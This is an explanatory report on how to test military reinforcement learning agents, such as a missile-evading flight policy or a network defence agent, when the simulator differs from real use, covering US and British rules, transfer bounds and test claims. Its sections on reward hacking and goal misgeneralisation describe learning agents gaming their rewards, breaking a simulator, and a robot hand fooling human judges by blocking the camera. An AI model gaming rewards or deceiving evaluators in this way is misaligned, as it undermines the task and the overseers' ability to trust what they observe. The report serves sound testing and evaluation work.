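# Testing reinforcement learning agents for defence when the test environment is not the environment of use

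## Reinforcement learning agents in defence and the rules for testing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software gets better at a task by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a score for the results, and changes its behaviour to make high scores more likely. The method has produced programs that play chess and Go as well as the best humans. Armed forces are now trying it on similar problems, where one side must make a long series of choices while the other side reacts. Most of the published work concerns air combat and the defence of computer networks.

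Reinforcement learning agents for defence nearly always learn in a simulator, and most of the evidence about their performance comes from simulators too. The aircraft, network or enemy an agent meets in use will differ from the simulated one, partly in ways nobody has thought to record. Testers therefore have to work out how far a result from one environment holds in another. Official testing rules exist for some kinds of AI, but the United States has so far mostly postponed them for reinforcement learning.

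### An agent that evades a missile

An agent might fly a fighter aircraft with the single task of avoiding an incoming missile. The state is the full situation at one instant, including the position, speed and heading of the aircraft and the missile, the fuel left in the missile's motor, and the wind. The agent receives only an observation, the part of the state that the aircraft's sensors pick up, perhaps the missile's bearing and the aircraft's own speed and altitude. It uses the observation to choose an action, such as a stick and throttle setting, and receives the next observation a fraction of a second later. An episode is one whole engagement, from the missile's launch until it hits or runs out of energy.

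Developers express what they want through the reward, a number that the simulator hands out after each action. The simplest scheme pays 1 at the end if the aircraft survives and nothing otherwise. The total over an episode is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ (the discount) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The discount affects what behaviour the agent learns. Suppose the agent acts twenty times a second and is rewarded for surviving a thirty-second engagement, so the reward comes after about 600 actions. When the first action is evaluated, that reward counts for about 0.002 of its value if γ is 0.99, and about 0.55 if γ is 0.999. With the lower setting, the survival reward has almost no effect on which opening manoeuvre the agent learns, even though that manoeuvre may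 decide whether the agent survives.

A single score at the end of an episode gives the training process little information, so developers often add small rewards along the way, for instance for increasing the distance to the missile. Each added reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour. If the simulator ends an episode when the aircraft leaves the map, and the scoring counts that as survival, the agent will probably learn to fly off the map. Engineers call this reward hacking. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists detecting and diagnosing reward hacking as a key function of testing.

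The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters. At first the policy acts more or less at random, and the missile nearly always hits the aircraft. The training algorithm runs a batch of episodes and compares the return that followed each action with the typical return from that situation. It makes the actions that beat the typical return slightly more probable and the others slightly less, then runs a new batch with the changed policy. Training can take millions of episodes, far too many to run with real missiles and aircraft, so it happens in simulation. Chance also affects training at many points, so two runs of the same procedure with different random starting points (training seeds) produce different policies.

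When developers use a policy outside the simulator where it learned, the simulator is called the source environment and the new setting the target environment. Transfer learning means reusing in the target what the agent learned in the source, with or without more training. In zero-shot transfer, developers use the policy in the target without changing its parameters. In fine-tuning, they continue training it there, which produces a new policy that the old test results do not strictly describe. As a precaution during the original training, developers can use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings from episode to episode, such as the missile's turning ability or the sensor delay, in the hope that the real values fall within the range. If the policy survives 90 per cent of engagements in the source and 70 per cent in the target, the transfer gap is 20 percentage points.

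### What armed forces try such agents on

The most prominent examples are in air combat, where agents first fought simulated dogfights and some have since flown on a real aircraft, the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16. In network defence, agents practise isolating and restoring computers during a simulated intrusion. In electronic warfare, an agent might choose how to jam a radar that changes its own mode in response, so each side reacts to the other much as in the missile engagement.

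Reinforcement learning agents are also used as simulated opponents for training human pilots. This use is probably the easiest to test, because the agent stays in the simulator where it learned. The physics and sensors stay the same, and only the human opponent changes.

These examples vary widely in how close they are to actual use. Most are research, in which a team trains a policy in a simulator and publishes a score. A flight demonstration also gives evidence that a policy can control a real aircraft under supervision, but that is still far from a squadron relying on it in war. Public accounts of systems already in service rarely specify the kind of learning involved. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine and of Israel using AI for targeting in Gaza.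 It is unclear from those descriptions whether reinforcement learning is involved, and engineers can build both functions without it.

The US guidebook lists automated defensive weapon systems and electronic warfare systems among the applications of reinforcement learning, but the list names no programme, and its reference is the standard academic textbook. Elsewhere in the guidebook, the Department of Defense describes uses within the department as "emerging". This suggests that the technology is still being introduced rather than in wide service, though classified programmes could change that conclusion.

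### Developmental and operational testing

The US military divides testing into two main kinds, developmental and operational. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force, defines developmental testing as examining whether a system complies with its contract and can reach its key performance figures. It defines operational testing as measuring whether the system can accomplish a mission when representative personnel use it in its planned environment.

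For the missile-evading agent, a developmental test might measure the survival rate against a specified missile model and check that the policy's commands stay within the limits of the airframe. An operational test would install the function in aircraft flown by ordinary squadron pilots and measure whether more of them survive a realistic mission. If the pilots distrust the sudden automatic turns and switch the function off, that counts against the system, however well the policy performs on its own.

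The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the Pentagon's operational testing. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York air defence gun, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

### Why a policy is harder to test than an image classifier

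Existing procedures for testing AI suit an image classifier well. A tester collects pictures the developers have never seen, people label each one "tank" or "truck", and the score is the share the classifier gets right. Every picture has a known answer, and the pictures stay the same however the classifier labels them.

A policy has no such answer key. Suppose the agent makes a hard left turn four seconds after launch, loses speed in the turn, and is hit by the missile twenty seconds later. The hit alone doesn't show whether the turn was a mistake. The Department of Defense explains in its guidebook that testers can judge individual choices in reinforcement learning only at the end of the task, by how well the model reached its goal. Even then, the outcome results from all of the run's roughly 600 actions together. A tester with a simulator can estimate the turn's effect by restoring the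 situation at second four, substituting a right turn, running the rest of the engagement a thousand times and comparing the survival rates. The estimate assumes that the same policy flies the remaining seconds. It is also only as accurate as the simulated missile, because a different missile might change which turn is better.

The other trouble is that a policy's actions determine which situations it meets. Leaving sensors aside, the probability of one particular episode is

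P(episode) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

where p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T is the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. A classifier does not appear in the formula for its own test cases, because the tester draws them from a fixed pool. Here π and T alternate all the way through. Change the policy slightly and it flies into different situations. Change the environment slightly and the unchanged policy does the same.

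The formula has two practical consequences. First, even ten thousand recorded engagements with last year's policy are weak evidence about this year's, except for situations that both policies reach. Second, a tester who lists scenarios in advance fixes only p(s₀), the starting positions, so the list will not include the awkward situations that the agent itself creates later in an engagement.

### The US manual and its exclusion

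The main American rulebook for operational tests of AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since 9 December 2024. It covers systems that use machine learning, neural networks and other adaptive algorithms, and focuses on supervised learning (training on labelled examples, as with the tank and truck pictures), where test procedures are most mature. Under paragraph 1.1.b, however, the manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The department commits to updating the manual when test procedures for these mature.

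A weapon that contains a learned policy still falls under the general requirements for operational tests. If it can select and engage targets by itself, it also falls under DoD Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the directive requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and it requires realistic testing that includes an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. These requirements apply to any learning method. The directive's wording may have changed since, because a presidential memorandum that Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised in June gave the department 90 days to update it.

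A reinforcement learning programme lacks an agreed standard, specific to AI, for what evidence is enough. Parts of the Department of Defense manual would carry over easily if it applied to such programmes. Under the manual, testers evaluate a model inside the complete system and with its human crew, and consider what happens when engineers compress or convert the model to run on another platform. The same issue arises when a policy moves from one aircraft type to another.

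The core of the manual fits reinforcement learning less well, because it concerns datasets. It describes an independent test dataset that shares no instance with the training data, stays hidden from the developers, and contains some examples unlike anything in training. A policy that learns by acting in a simulator has no set of labelled examples to hold back. The nearest equivalent would be hidden environments, with missile models, opponents and sensor faults that the developers never had access to. Someone would have to build these environments, show that they resemble reality, and decide how many are enough, and the procedures for doing so are roughly what would have to "mature".

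A system might use a supervised network to pick the missile out of the sensor data and a reinforcement learning policy to decide how to turn. The manual's paragraphs on applicability contain no rule for such a combination. Read literally, the manual covers the network but not the policy, although it also directs testers to evaluate AI models as integrated with one another.

The exclusion was still in place in July 2026, when the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed the manual with its original date and no recorded change (the Pentagon took on the name Department of War in September 2025). The department was still issuing test manuals, and the same list contained a new one on cyber developmental testing from February 2026. A revision may be coming, since the director promised in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy,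 guidance and manuals. The report's introduction mentions autonomy and AI among the technologies that testers must keep up with, but sets no date for reinforcement learning procedures.

### The guidebooks, and the British directive

In its February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense covers reinforcement learning briefly. It defines the method, asks testers to look for reward hacking, and leaves a "more complete discussion" to future releases. The guidebook's general advice on machine learning still applies. Testers should join a project early and measure worst-case performance separately from average performance, since standard test designs tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are.

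As of June 2026, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no later release. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the log omits the guidebook on autonomous systems that the department published in September 2025.

This newer guidebook focuses on the whole machine. It treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as one way to carry it out. In the missile example, the policy's survival rate in a simulator would be a measure of performance for the AI, and whether the aircraft completes its mission would be a measure of effectiveness for the autonomous system. Much of what the Department of Defense adds is useful for testing a learned policy: sections on systems that keep learning in service, stand-in aircraft and vehicles for early trials, adversarial testing, and automatic domain randomisation as a tool for planning tests. The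 department intends to update the guidebook fairly often.

However, the guidebook covers systems that act physically in the air, in water, on the ground or in space, and excludes software that does not. It therefore covers an agent that flies an aircraft but appears to leave out one that defends a computer network. A team testing a network defence agent has an operational manual that excludes the agent's learning method, an AI guidebook that leaves the details for later, and an autonomy guidebook written for physical systems.

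Guidebooks are also only advisory, and the Pentagon has followed even its own AI principles unevenly. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI capabilities do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

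British guidance starts from responsibility, whereas the American manual starts from test procedure. The Ministry of Defence issued the directive part of Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI, including reliability, into duties for defence organisations and project teams. Organisations must appoint a senior officer accountable for responsible AI, and teams must assess ethical risks and gather evidence of safety and reliability over the life of a system. For a reinforcement learning agent, the directive establishes who has to be satisfied, but not how many engagements a tester should run or in how many simulators.

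### The test offices since 2025

DOT&E wrote the manual that excludes reinforcement learning, so the promised update falls to the same office, which is now much smaller. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered its immediate reorganisation in a memorandum of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The stated reason was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the office had 94 people at the time, and the order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Authorised civilian posts, filled or not, fell from 126 to 30, according to the Office of Senator Warren, which cites a GAO audit. The number of programmes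 the office oversees fell from 265 to 173.

The audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), gives the reorganisation some credit for streamlining processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and oversaw some programmes in areas where they lacked expertise. A halted support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff told the auditors that the losses made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. This is a judgement of risk by people with an interest in the matter, not a count of missed defects. Still, the loss of specialists matters for reinforcement learning because the missing procedures require people who understand both the method and the weapon.

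New software may well enter through the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding, where oversight is weakest. Of roughly 110 such efforts, 15 were on the oversight list in February 2026, and some DOT&E staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. Terrill (2026) reported in August, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that DOT&E had also removed all its public reports from its website. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, have asked for their return.

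The CNAS study, published two months before the cuts, found that the capacity for testing AI already needed work. At its launch, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, now retired, warned that the race with China could squeeze testing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* quotes him as giving the reason that "the adversary always gets a vote". In its account of test resources, DOT&E writes that deficiencies there compromise the department's capacity to test and field effective systems.

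Several CNAS recommendations bear on learned policies. The study recommends that the Pentagon identify AI systems needing special scrutiny by their characteristics, rather than by a common definition or a vendor's own report. It also recommends that contracts require vendors to disclose their design techniques, so that testers do not face "hidden AI". Testers need that information to apply the exclusion in the operational manual, because the exclusion names a technique. Reinforcement learning is good at producing novel tactics, but the study cautions that even effective ones can put off the testers and operators who must later accept them.

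Its main proposal on capacity is a common stock of validated simulation tools, including shared models of environments and threats, to replace the tools each programme now builds for itself. This would save money and make results comparable. It is also risky for reinforcement learning, because training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including exploiting its errors. If the missile in a shared model turns slightly too slowly, every policy trained on that model can learn to exploit the error, and a test on the same model will count this as skill.

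## Why a policy behaves differently in another environment

A frozen policy turns observations into actions in the same way wherever it runs, so if it does worse in a new environment, something around it has changed. In the formula for the probability of an episode, a new environment can change p(s₀), the mix of starting states, or T, which covers both the physics and how everyone else acts. It can also change the sensors, which determine how much of the state the policy observes, and the goal, which determines what counts as success. The formula includes neither of these.

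Inaccurate simulators cause only some of the differences in a policy's behaviour between environments. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports on a November 2025 workshop where 25 practitioners discussed simulators for network defence. It describes two gaps between a simulator and the real network. The virtualisation gap is whatever the simulator gets wrong about the machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from developers' choices in turning network defence into a reinforcement learning task, such as what the agent observes, how long a step lasts and what earns a reward. The modelling gap would remain even if the simulator copied the network perfectly, so a tester who checks only the simulator's fidelity can miss it.

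### Physics and timing

Suppose developers train the missile-evading agent on a light fighter and then install it in a heavier one. In training, a full pull on the stick produced a hard turn within half a second, and the policy learned to start its turn at the last moment that still worked. The heavier aircraft takes longer to build up the same turn, so the policy picks a sensible manoeuvre but starts it too late, and the missile hits. A tester could see this by plotting the commanded turn rate against the achieved turn rate. The commands would look much as they did in the lighter aircraft, but the response would lag behind them.

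Changing the aircraft also changes the software between the policy and the control surfaces. The test pilot Gregory Search explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the F-16 does not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance. A flight control computer keeps it stable and translates the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. A policy that flies with stick and throttle has learned how one particular computer responds to its inputs. On another type of aircraft, the same stick movement may produce a different manoeuvre.

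Added delay makes a policy react to an outdated situation. The missile-evading agent acts every 50 milliseconds, so an extra 150 milliseconds between sensor and policy puts it three steps behind. A missile closing at 1,000 metres a second covers 150 metres in that time. The policy also hasn't yet seen the effect of its last three commands, so it tends to repeat them, overshoot and then correct too strongly. In the recordings, the stick swings from side to side. A tester can find out how much delay the policy tolerates by adding delay to the simulator one step at a time and noting where the survival rate drops.

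*Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) cites studies going back to 2011 in which agents trained and tested in one environment could not cope with even small changes to it. The paper's own experiments varied factors such as wind direction and limb length in simulated robots, so they support the general point but give no figure for an aircraft.

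In network defence, the usual problem is the length of a step. In many simulators, attacker and defender take turns, and every action takes one turn. On a real network, restoring a computer may take minutes, and the attacker keeps working in the meantime. A policy trained in a turn-based simulator may order a restoration, find the computer still compromised at the next step, and order it again while the intrusion spreads elsewhere. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulators in which actions have different durations and can overlap. If developers keep the turns to save computing time, they should at least measure how much the policy depends on them.

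### Sensors

According to Search, the agent in the X-62A trials received the other aircraft's data directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, so it did not have to find its opponent. Real sensors could deliver megabits every second, which the onboard computer would have to interpret. Real sensor data also contains errors. Radar can be ambiguous about range and speed, infrared trackers lose targets that do not stand out against the sky, and warning receivers report threats that don't exist. An aircraft that loses GPS and falls back on inertial navigation can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, the error is only about 12 metres over a thirty-second engagement, but about 1.5 kilometres after an hour's flight, which could put the aircraft on the wrong side of a border.

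A policy trained on perfect data treats every reading as true, because no reading in training was false. If the warning receiver reports a phantom missile, the policy may use up speed and height evading it and have too little of either left when the real missile arrives. If the infrared track drops out and the software fills the gap with zeros, the policy may respond as though the missile were straight ahead. Testers can isolate this kind of failure fairly cleanly because the simulator keeps the true state. They run the same engagements twice, once with perfect data and once with realistic sensor errors, and keep the physics and the opponent the same. Any difference in survival beyond chance then comes from the observations.

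Some network defence simulators give the agent what workshop participants called "magic" observations, such as a flag that shows whether an attacker controls a given computer. No real monitoring tool supplies that flag reliably. A policy that relies on it has learned to respond to intrusions but not to detect them, so on a real network it lacks the signal it was trained to respond to. Conversely, Hicks and colleagues warn that some simulators give the agent less information than a human operator would have, so the source score may understate what an agent could do.

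A policy that copes with a little sensor noise and with a lot of it could still fail somewhere in between. Aircraft designers know where physical behaviour stops changing smoothly, for example near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense points out in its AI guidebook that for most machine learning methods, no theory predicts where such abrupt changes occur, and unacceptable behaviour can turn up in scattered patches across the whole range of conditions.

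### Opponents, users and starting situations

An agent learns about its enemy the same way it learns about gravity, from what happens after each action. If the enemy always behaves the same way in training, the policy can come to depend on that behaviour. Most network defence simulators use one or more attackers with a fixed strategy. Suppose the scripted attacker always scans the network before breaking in, and the policy learns to isolate any computer that a scan touches. The policy would then leave alone an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and does not scan. The log would show a long run of "do nothing" actions while the number of compromised machines rises. Repeating the test with only the attacker changed would confirm the cause. An opponent trained to beat the policy would be even harder to defend against.

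Air combat research has the same limitation. Search writes that the X-62A work did not include uncooperative adversaries. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, describes agents that developed team tactics which fighter pilots recognised from their own training. This is decent evidence that the tactics make sense, but little evidence of how they would fare against an enemy who adjusts to them. The thesis leaves adaptive opponents and three-dimensional engagements for future work.

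If a simulated network has no ordinary users, disconnecting computers disturbs nobody, and an agent may learn to do it at the slightest suspicion. On a working network, the same policy could keep attackers out but also stop everyone from doing their jobs, and a tester who counts only intrusions would still give it an excellent score.

A different mix of starting situations can change the result, even when the physics, sensors and opponents are the same. Episodes in network defence usually begin with a clean network. Hicks and colleagues note that real intruders may have gained access months or years before they attack. The agent could therefore start out defending a network that is already partly compromised. A policy with no experience of such networks might keep defending the entry points while the attacker moves around inside.

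An average score can hide how much a policy's success depends on the starting conditions. Suppose a policy succeeds in 94 per cent of episodes that start clean and 20 per cent of those that start with an intruder inside the network. If 5 per cent of test episodes start with an intruder, the overall success rate is about 90 per cent. If half the episodes in actual use start that way, the rate falls to 57 per cent, although the policy, the network and the attacker are the same. A tester can see this only by reporting results separately for each type of start.

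### A different goal

The new environment may also require a different goal. Hicks and colleagues give an example of a typical reward scheme in network defence: −2 when an attacker compromises a computer, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for waiting. Restoring a computer therefore scores 1.1 points less than waiting, so, ignoring discounting, it is worthwhile if it prevents more than 0.55 compromises on average. If the computer runs an air defence display, and taking it offline does as much harm as ten ordinary restorations, the threshold should be about five compromises. The frozen policy will still restore the machine at the old threshold, because it receives no reward in use and no other signal of the change.

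If the tester scores these episodes with the old reward, the agent seems to perform well. The error shows up only in a measure based on the mission, such as how many minutes operators had no display.

### How small errors compound

Developers often defend a simulator by showing that it predicts the next moment very accurately. How much that is worth depends on the number of steps in an episode. Suppose that, from any given state and action, two environments produce different next states with probability at most e. Then the success rate of a frozen policy over H steps can differ between them by at most

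1 − (1 − e)^H

We can see why by running both environments side by side from the same start, with their random draws paired so that the two runs agree as often as possible. While both runs are in the same state, the policy gets the same observation and takes the same action, so the next states match with probability at least 1 − e. The runs therefore stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H. Pairs that stay together have the same outcome in both environments, so only pairs that separate can contribute to the difference in success rates, and they make up at most 1 − (1 − e)^H of the total.

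For episodes of 100 steps, and for the missile engagement with its 600, the largest possible differences are as follows.

| Mismatch per step (e) | 100 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 percentage point | 6 percentage points |
| 0.001 | 10 percentage points | 45 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 63 percentage points | 99.8 percentage points |

A simulator that gets 99 steps out of 100 right guarantees practically nothing about how a policy will perform in use over 600 steps. To guarantee that results in test and use differ by no more than 5 points in the missile engagement, the mismatch would have to stay below about one step in 11,700.

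A similar result exists for discounted return, where it goes by the name of the simulation lemma. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002. Suppose every step pays between 0 and 1 and both environments pay the same rewards. The highest possible return is then 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99. According to the lemma, the returns of one policy in the two environments differ by at most

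γe / (1 − γ)²

With e at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the lemma's bound on the difference in score is 99. A policy with the maximum score of 100 in the simulator could score 1 in the aircraft and still be within that bound, so at these values the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

Part of the trouble is a wasteful proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument adds a fresh error at every step, as if all the runs were still together. With a mismatch of 0.01, it has used up the entire probability after 100 steps and keeps on adding. Lobel and Parr count only the runs that have not yet separated, as in the side-by-side argument above, and arrive at

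1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

For the same values, this bound is about 50 instead of 99. Lobel and Parr show that no better general bound is possible by constructing two environments that differ by exactly this amount. In one, the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step forever, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. An aircraft with a small chance per step of entering an unrecoverable spin would be close to this case. Even the better bound weakens as the discount factor γ approaches 1. With γ at 0.999, it allows a loss of about 909 out of 1,000.

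Both calculations assume that the two environments have the same starting situations, a condition that *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) includes in the lemma. A policy used in an environment with different starting situations can lose more than the calculations give.

High accuracy per step therefore does not guarantee transfer. The value of e is also hard to establish, because it has to hold in every state that the policy reaches. Engineers typically check a simulator against recorded flights by human pilots, and a learned policy may fly in ways that no pilot has tried. The speed of a real aircraft also never exactly equals the simulated speed, so if states must match exactly to count as equal, they differ at almost every step and the bound is useless. Testers can treat states as equal when they are close enough, but then they have to assume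 that the policy acts similarly in nearly equal states. That assumption also needs to be tested, given the brittleness that the Department of Defense describes.

But a weak guarantee is not evidence that transfer will fail. In the argument, every separated pair of runs counts as a possible loss, though most separations are probably harmless. If a gust pushes the real aircraft two metres to the left of the simulated one, a decent policy corrects for it, and both aircraft survive. The transfer gap can be zero even when the bound is 63 percentage points. How close the gap comes to the bound depends on whether the policy can recover from its errors, which testers have to measure.

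### Reward hacking

The bounds apply to any policy, including one chosen at random. A trained policy deserves more suspicion because training selects for high reward in the simulator, even where the simulator is wrong. If a simulator underestimates drag in one corner of the flight envelope, a trained policy may spend most of its time there because simulated turns lose the least speed, while a random policy will rarely go there. A simulator can therefore be accurate on average and still be wrong in the states the policy visits most.

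This is one form of reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives a formal definition from the research literature, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward, the one the designer had in mind. Most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. In one of the paper's examples, a drone earns reward for providing radio coverage and learns to hover near its users while its battery runs dangerously low.

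*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, most of them recounted by the researchers involved. The case closest to combat comes from the computer game StarCraft II, where a team of agents fights a simulated army. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. Some of these units have shields that grow back, and the agents repeatedly shot the shields down and let them recover instead of destroying the units. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents broke the simulator.

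In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players without ever finishing the race. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, even though it caught fire and rammed other boats.

Watching an agent does not always show whether it has done the task. In another of the 26 cases, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues for depth. Testers who review engagements on a single display could be misled in a similar way, and they could ask for a second view or a direct measurement of contact.

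The transfer gap, the difference in return between the simulator and the target environment, can reveal a flaw in the simulator but miss a flaw in the reward. If the policy exploits a simulated missile that turns too slowly, its return drops when it meets a real one, so the gap exposes the problem, though rather late. If the policy exploits the reward, the trick may work equally well in the target environment, so the return stays high and the transfer gap is zero even though the mission fails. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends logging real task measures separately from the reward. Hicks and colleagues recommend the same for network defence, where most studies report only average return. Their suggested measures are which computers are attacked, how often, and where in the network the agent acts. To check for a suspected simulator bug, a tester can write a simple script to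 repeat the suspicious manoeuvre. If the script gets the same impossible result, the fault is in the simulator.

Hicks and colleagues also advise developers to use as few intermediate rewards as possible, and to reward only outcomes that are clearly part of the goal. This is harder when success is rare early in training, as it is for an agent learning to evade missiles.

### Goal misgeneralisation

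A policy can also pursue the wrong goal even when the simulator and the reward are both correct. This happens when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training and the agent learns the one the developers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so it could not memorise a route. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and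 went on to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin.

To check this reading, the researchers made the wall at the end permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and went through it every time. But the coin apparently had some influence on its behaviour, because the agent missed it somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

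In CoinRun, the agent went for the coin far more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to cope with coins placed anywhere. In a maze with a piece of cheese as the target, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped using location as its guide.

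The missile-evading agent could fail in the same way. Suppose every missile in training comes from the north, because that is where the scenario's enemy is. "Get away from the missile" and "fly south" then earn the same return. On a front where missiles come from the south, an agent that had learned to fly south would fly skilfully towards them. A test in the source environment cannot reveal this, even with thousands of new engagements, if every missile still comes from the north.

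Even in the target environment, a tester could not identify the cause of failure from the scores alone. An agent that exploits a simulator error and one that has learned the wrong goal both do well in the source and badly in the target. They fail differently, though, because the first attempts a manoeuvre that real physics does not allow, while the second flies well but arrives at the wrong place. A tester can check for a wrong goal by listing what always went together in training and then deliberately separating it. For example, if no missiles came from the south in training, the tester can launch a few hundred from there.

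Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested how well domain randomisation prevents agents from learning a false goal. They built three small maze tasks and varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the false one. In two of the tasks, agents trained with domain randomisation kept learning the false goal until about 10 per cent of the levels separated the two. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. They also prove why such levels do not suffice when they are rare. If returns run from 0 to 1 and only one level in a thousand separates the goals, an agent that always follows the false goal loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops slightly short of the best possible average return can easily leave its behaviour unchanged.

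A developer's assurance that training used domain randomisation doesn't establish which behaviour the agent learned. If every training missile is launched from the north, an agent can succeed by learning to "fly south" rather than "get away from the missile", even when the missile's turning ability and the sensor delay vary. The two behaviours lead to different results only if the developers also vary the launch direction, which requires them to realise that it matters.

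Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using an algorithm to find the missing cases. It selects training levels by regret, the difference between the agent's return and the best return possible in that level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is in an unusual place, so the algorithm picks such levels more and more often. In theory this rules out goal misgeneralisation if the optimisation is good enough and the simulator can produce the relevant levels. The method worked better than domain randomisation in most experiments, but it did worse in one task with keys and chests, where a version of the algorithm estimated the best possible return badly. The need for this estimate is a serious obstacle in an air combat simulator, where nobody knows the best possible return in a given engagement.

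Agents can also keep goals from earlier training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a certain shape and colour in small mazes. Most of the agents then had a second round of training with a different object. Brown and Young put each agent into mazes with two objects and recorded which one it went to first, for 276 pairs of objects. Although no agent had learned to choose between objects, the choices were so consistent that a simple ranking of the objects predicted about 90 per cent of the preferences in pairs that had not been used to make the ranking. Agents continued to favour features of the object from the first round, even when those features played no part in the second. For some pairs of goals, reversing the order of the two rounds changed the final preferences considerably.

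Mazes with coloured shapes differ greatly from air combat, where the size of the effect is unknown. If the effect carries over, a policy trained to defend one kind of network and then fine-tuned for another may keep some of its old priorities. Those priorities would show only when the old and new goals conflict, and a tester can construct such situations only with a record of every stage of training, including those before the current contract.

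## Stating the claim and measuring how far the environments differ

A requirement such as "shall evade threats" gives a tester nothing to disprove. If a missile hits the aircraft, the developer can reply that the requirement meant other missiles, or that nobody expected the agent to cope with so much jamming. A testable claim settles such arguments in advance. It names the policy, the operating envelope (the conditions in which the system is supposed to work), the opponents, the measure and the confidence. For the missile-evading agent, with invented numbers, it might read:

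> When policy 4.2 runs with frozen parameters on aircraft type A with flight control software 7, the aircraft survives at least 85 per cent of engagements with missile types M1 and M2 in every condition of the operating envelope, at 95 per cent confidence. The envelope covers launches from any direction at 10 to 40 kilometres, altitudes of 3,000 to 10,000 metres, sensor delays of up to 100 milliseconds, and at most one false missile warning per engagement. Survival means the aircraft is undamaged, above 300 metres and inside the exercise area when the missile runs out of energy.

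The version number excludes any fine-tuned successor. The aircraft and its flight control software belong in the claim because both change what a stick movement does. Naming M1 and M2 excludes every other missile, including an M1 with new guidance software. The definition of survival stops the agent from scoring by flying off the map.

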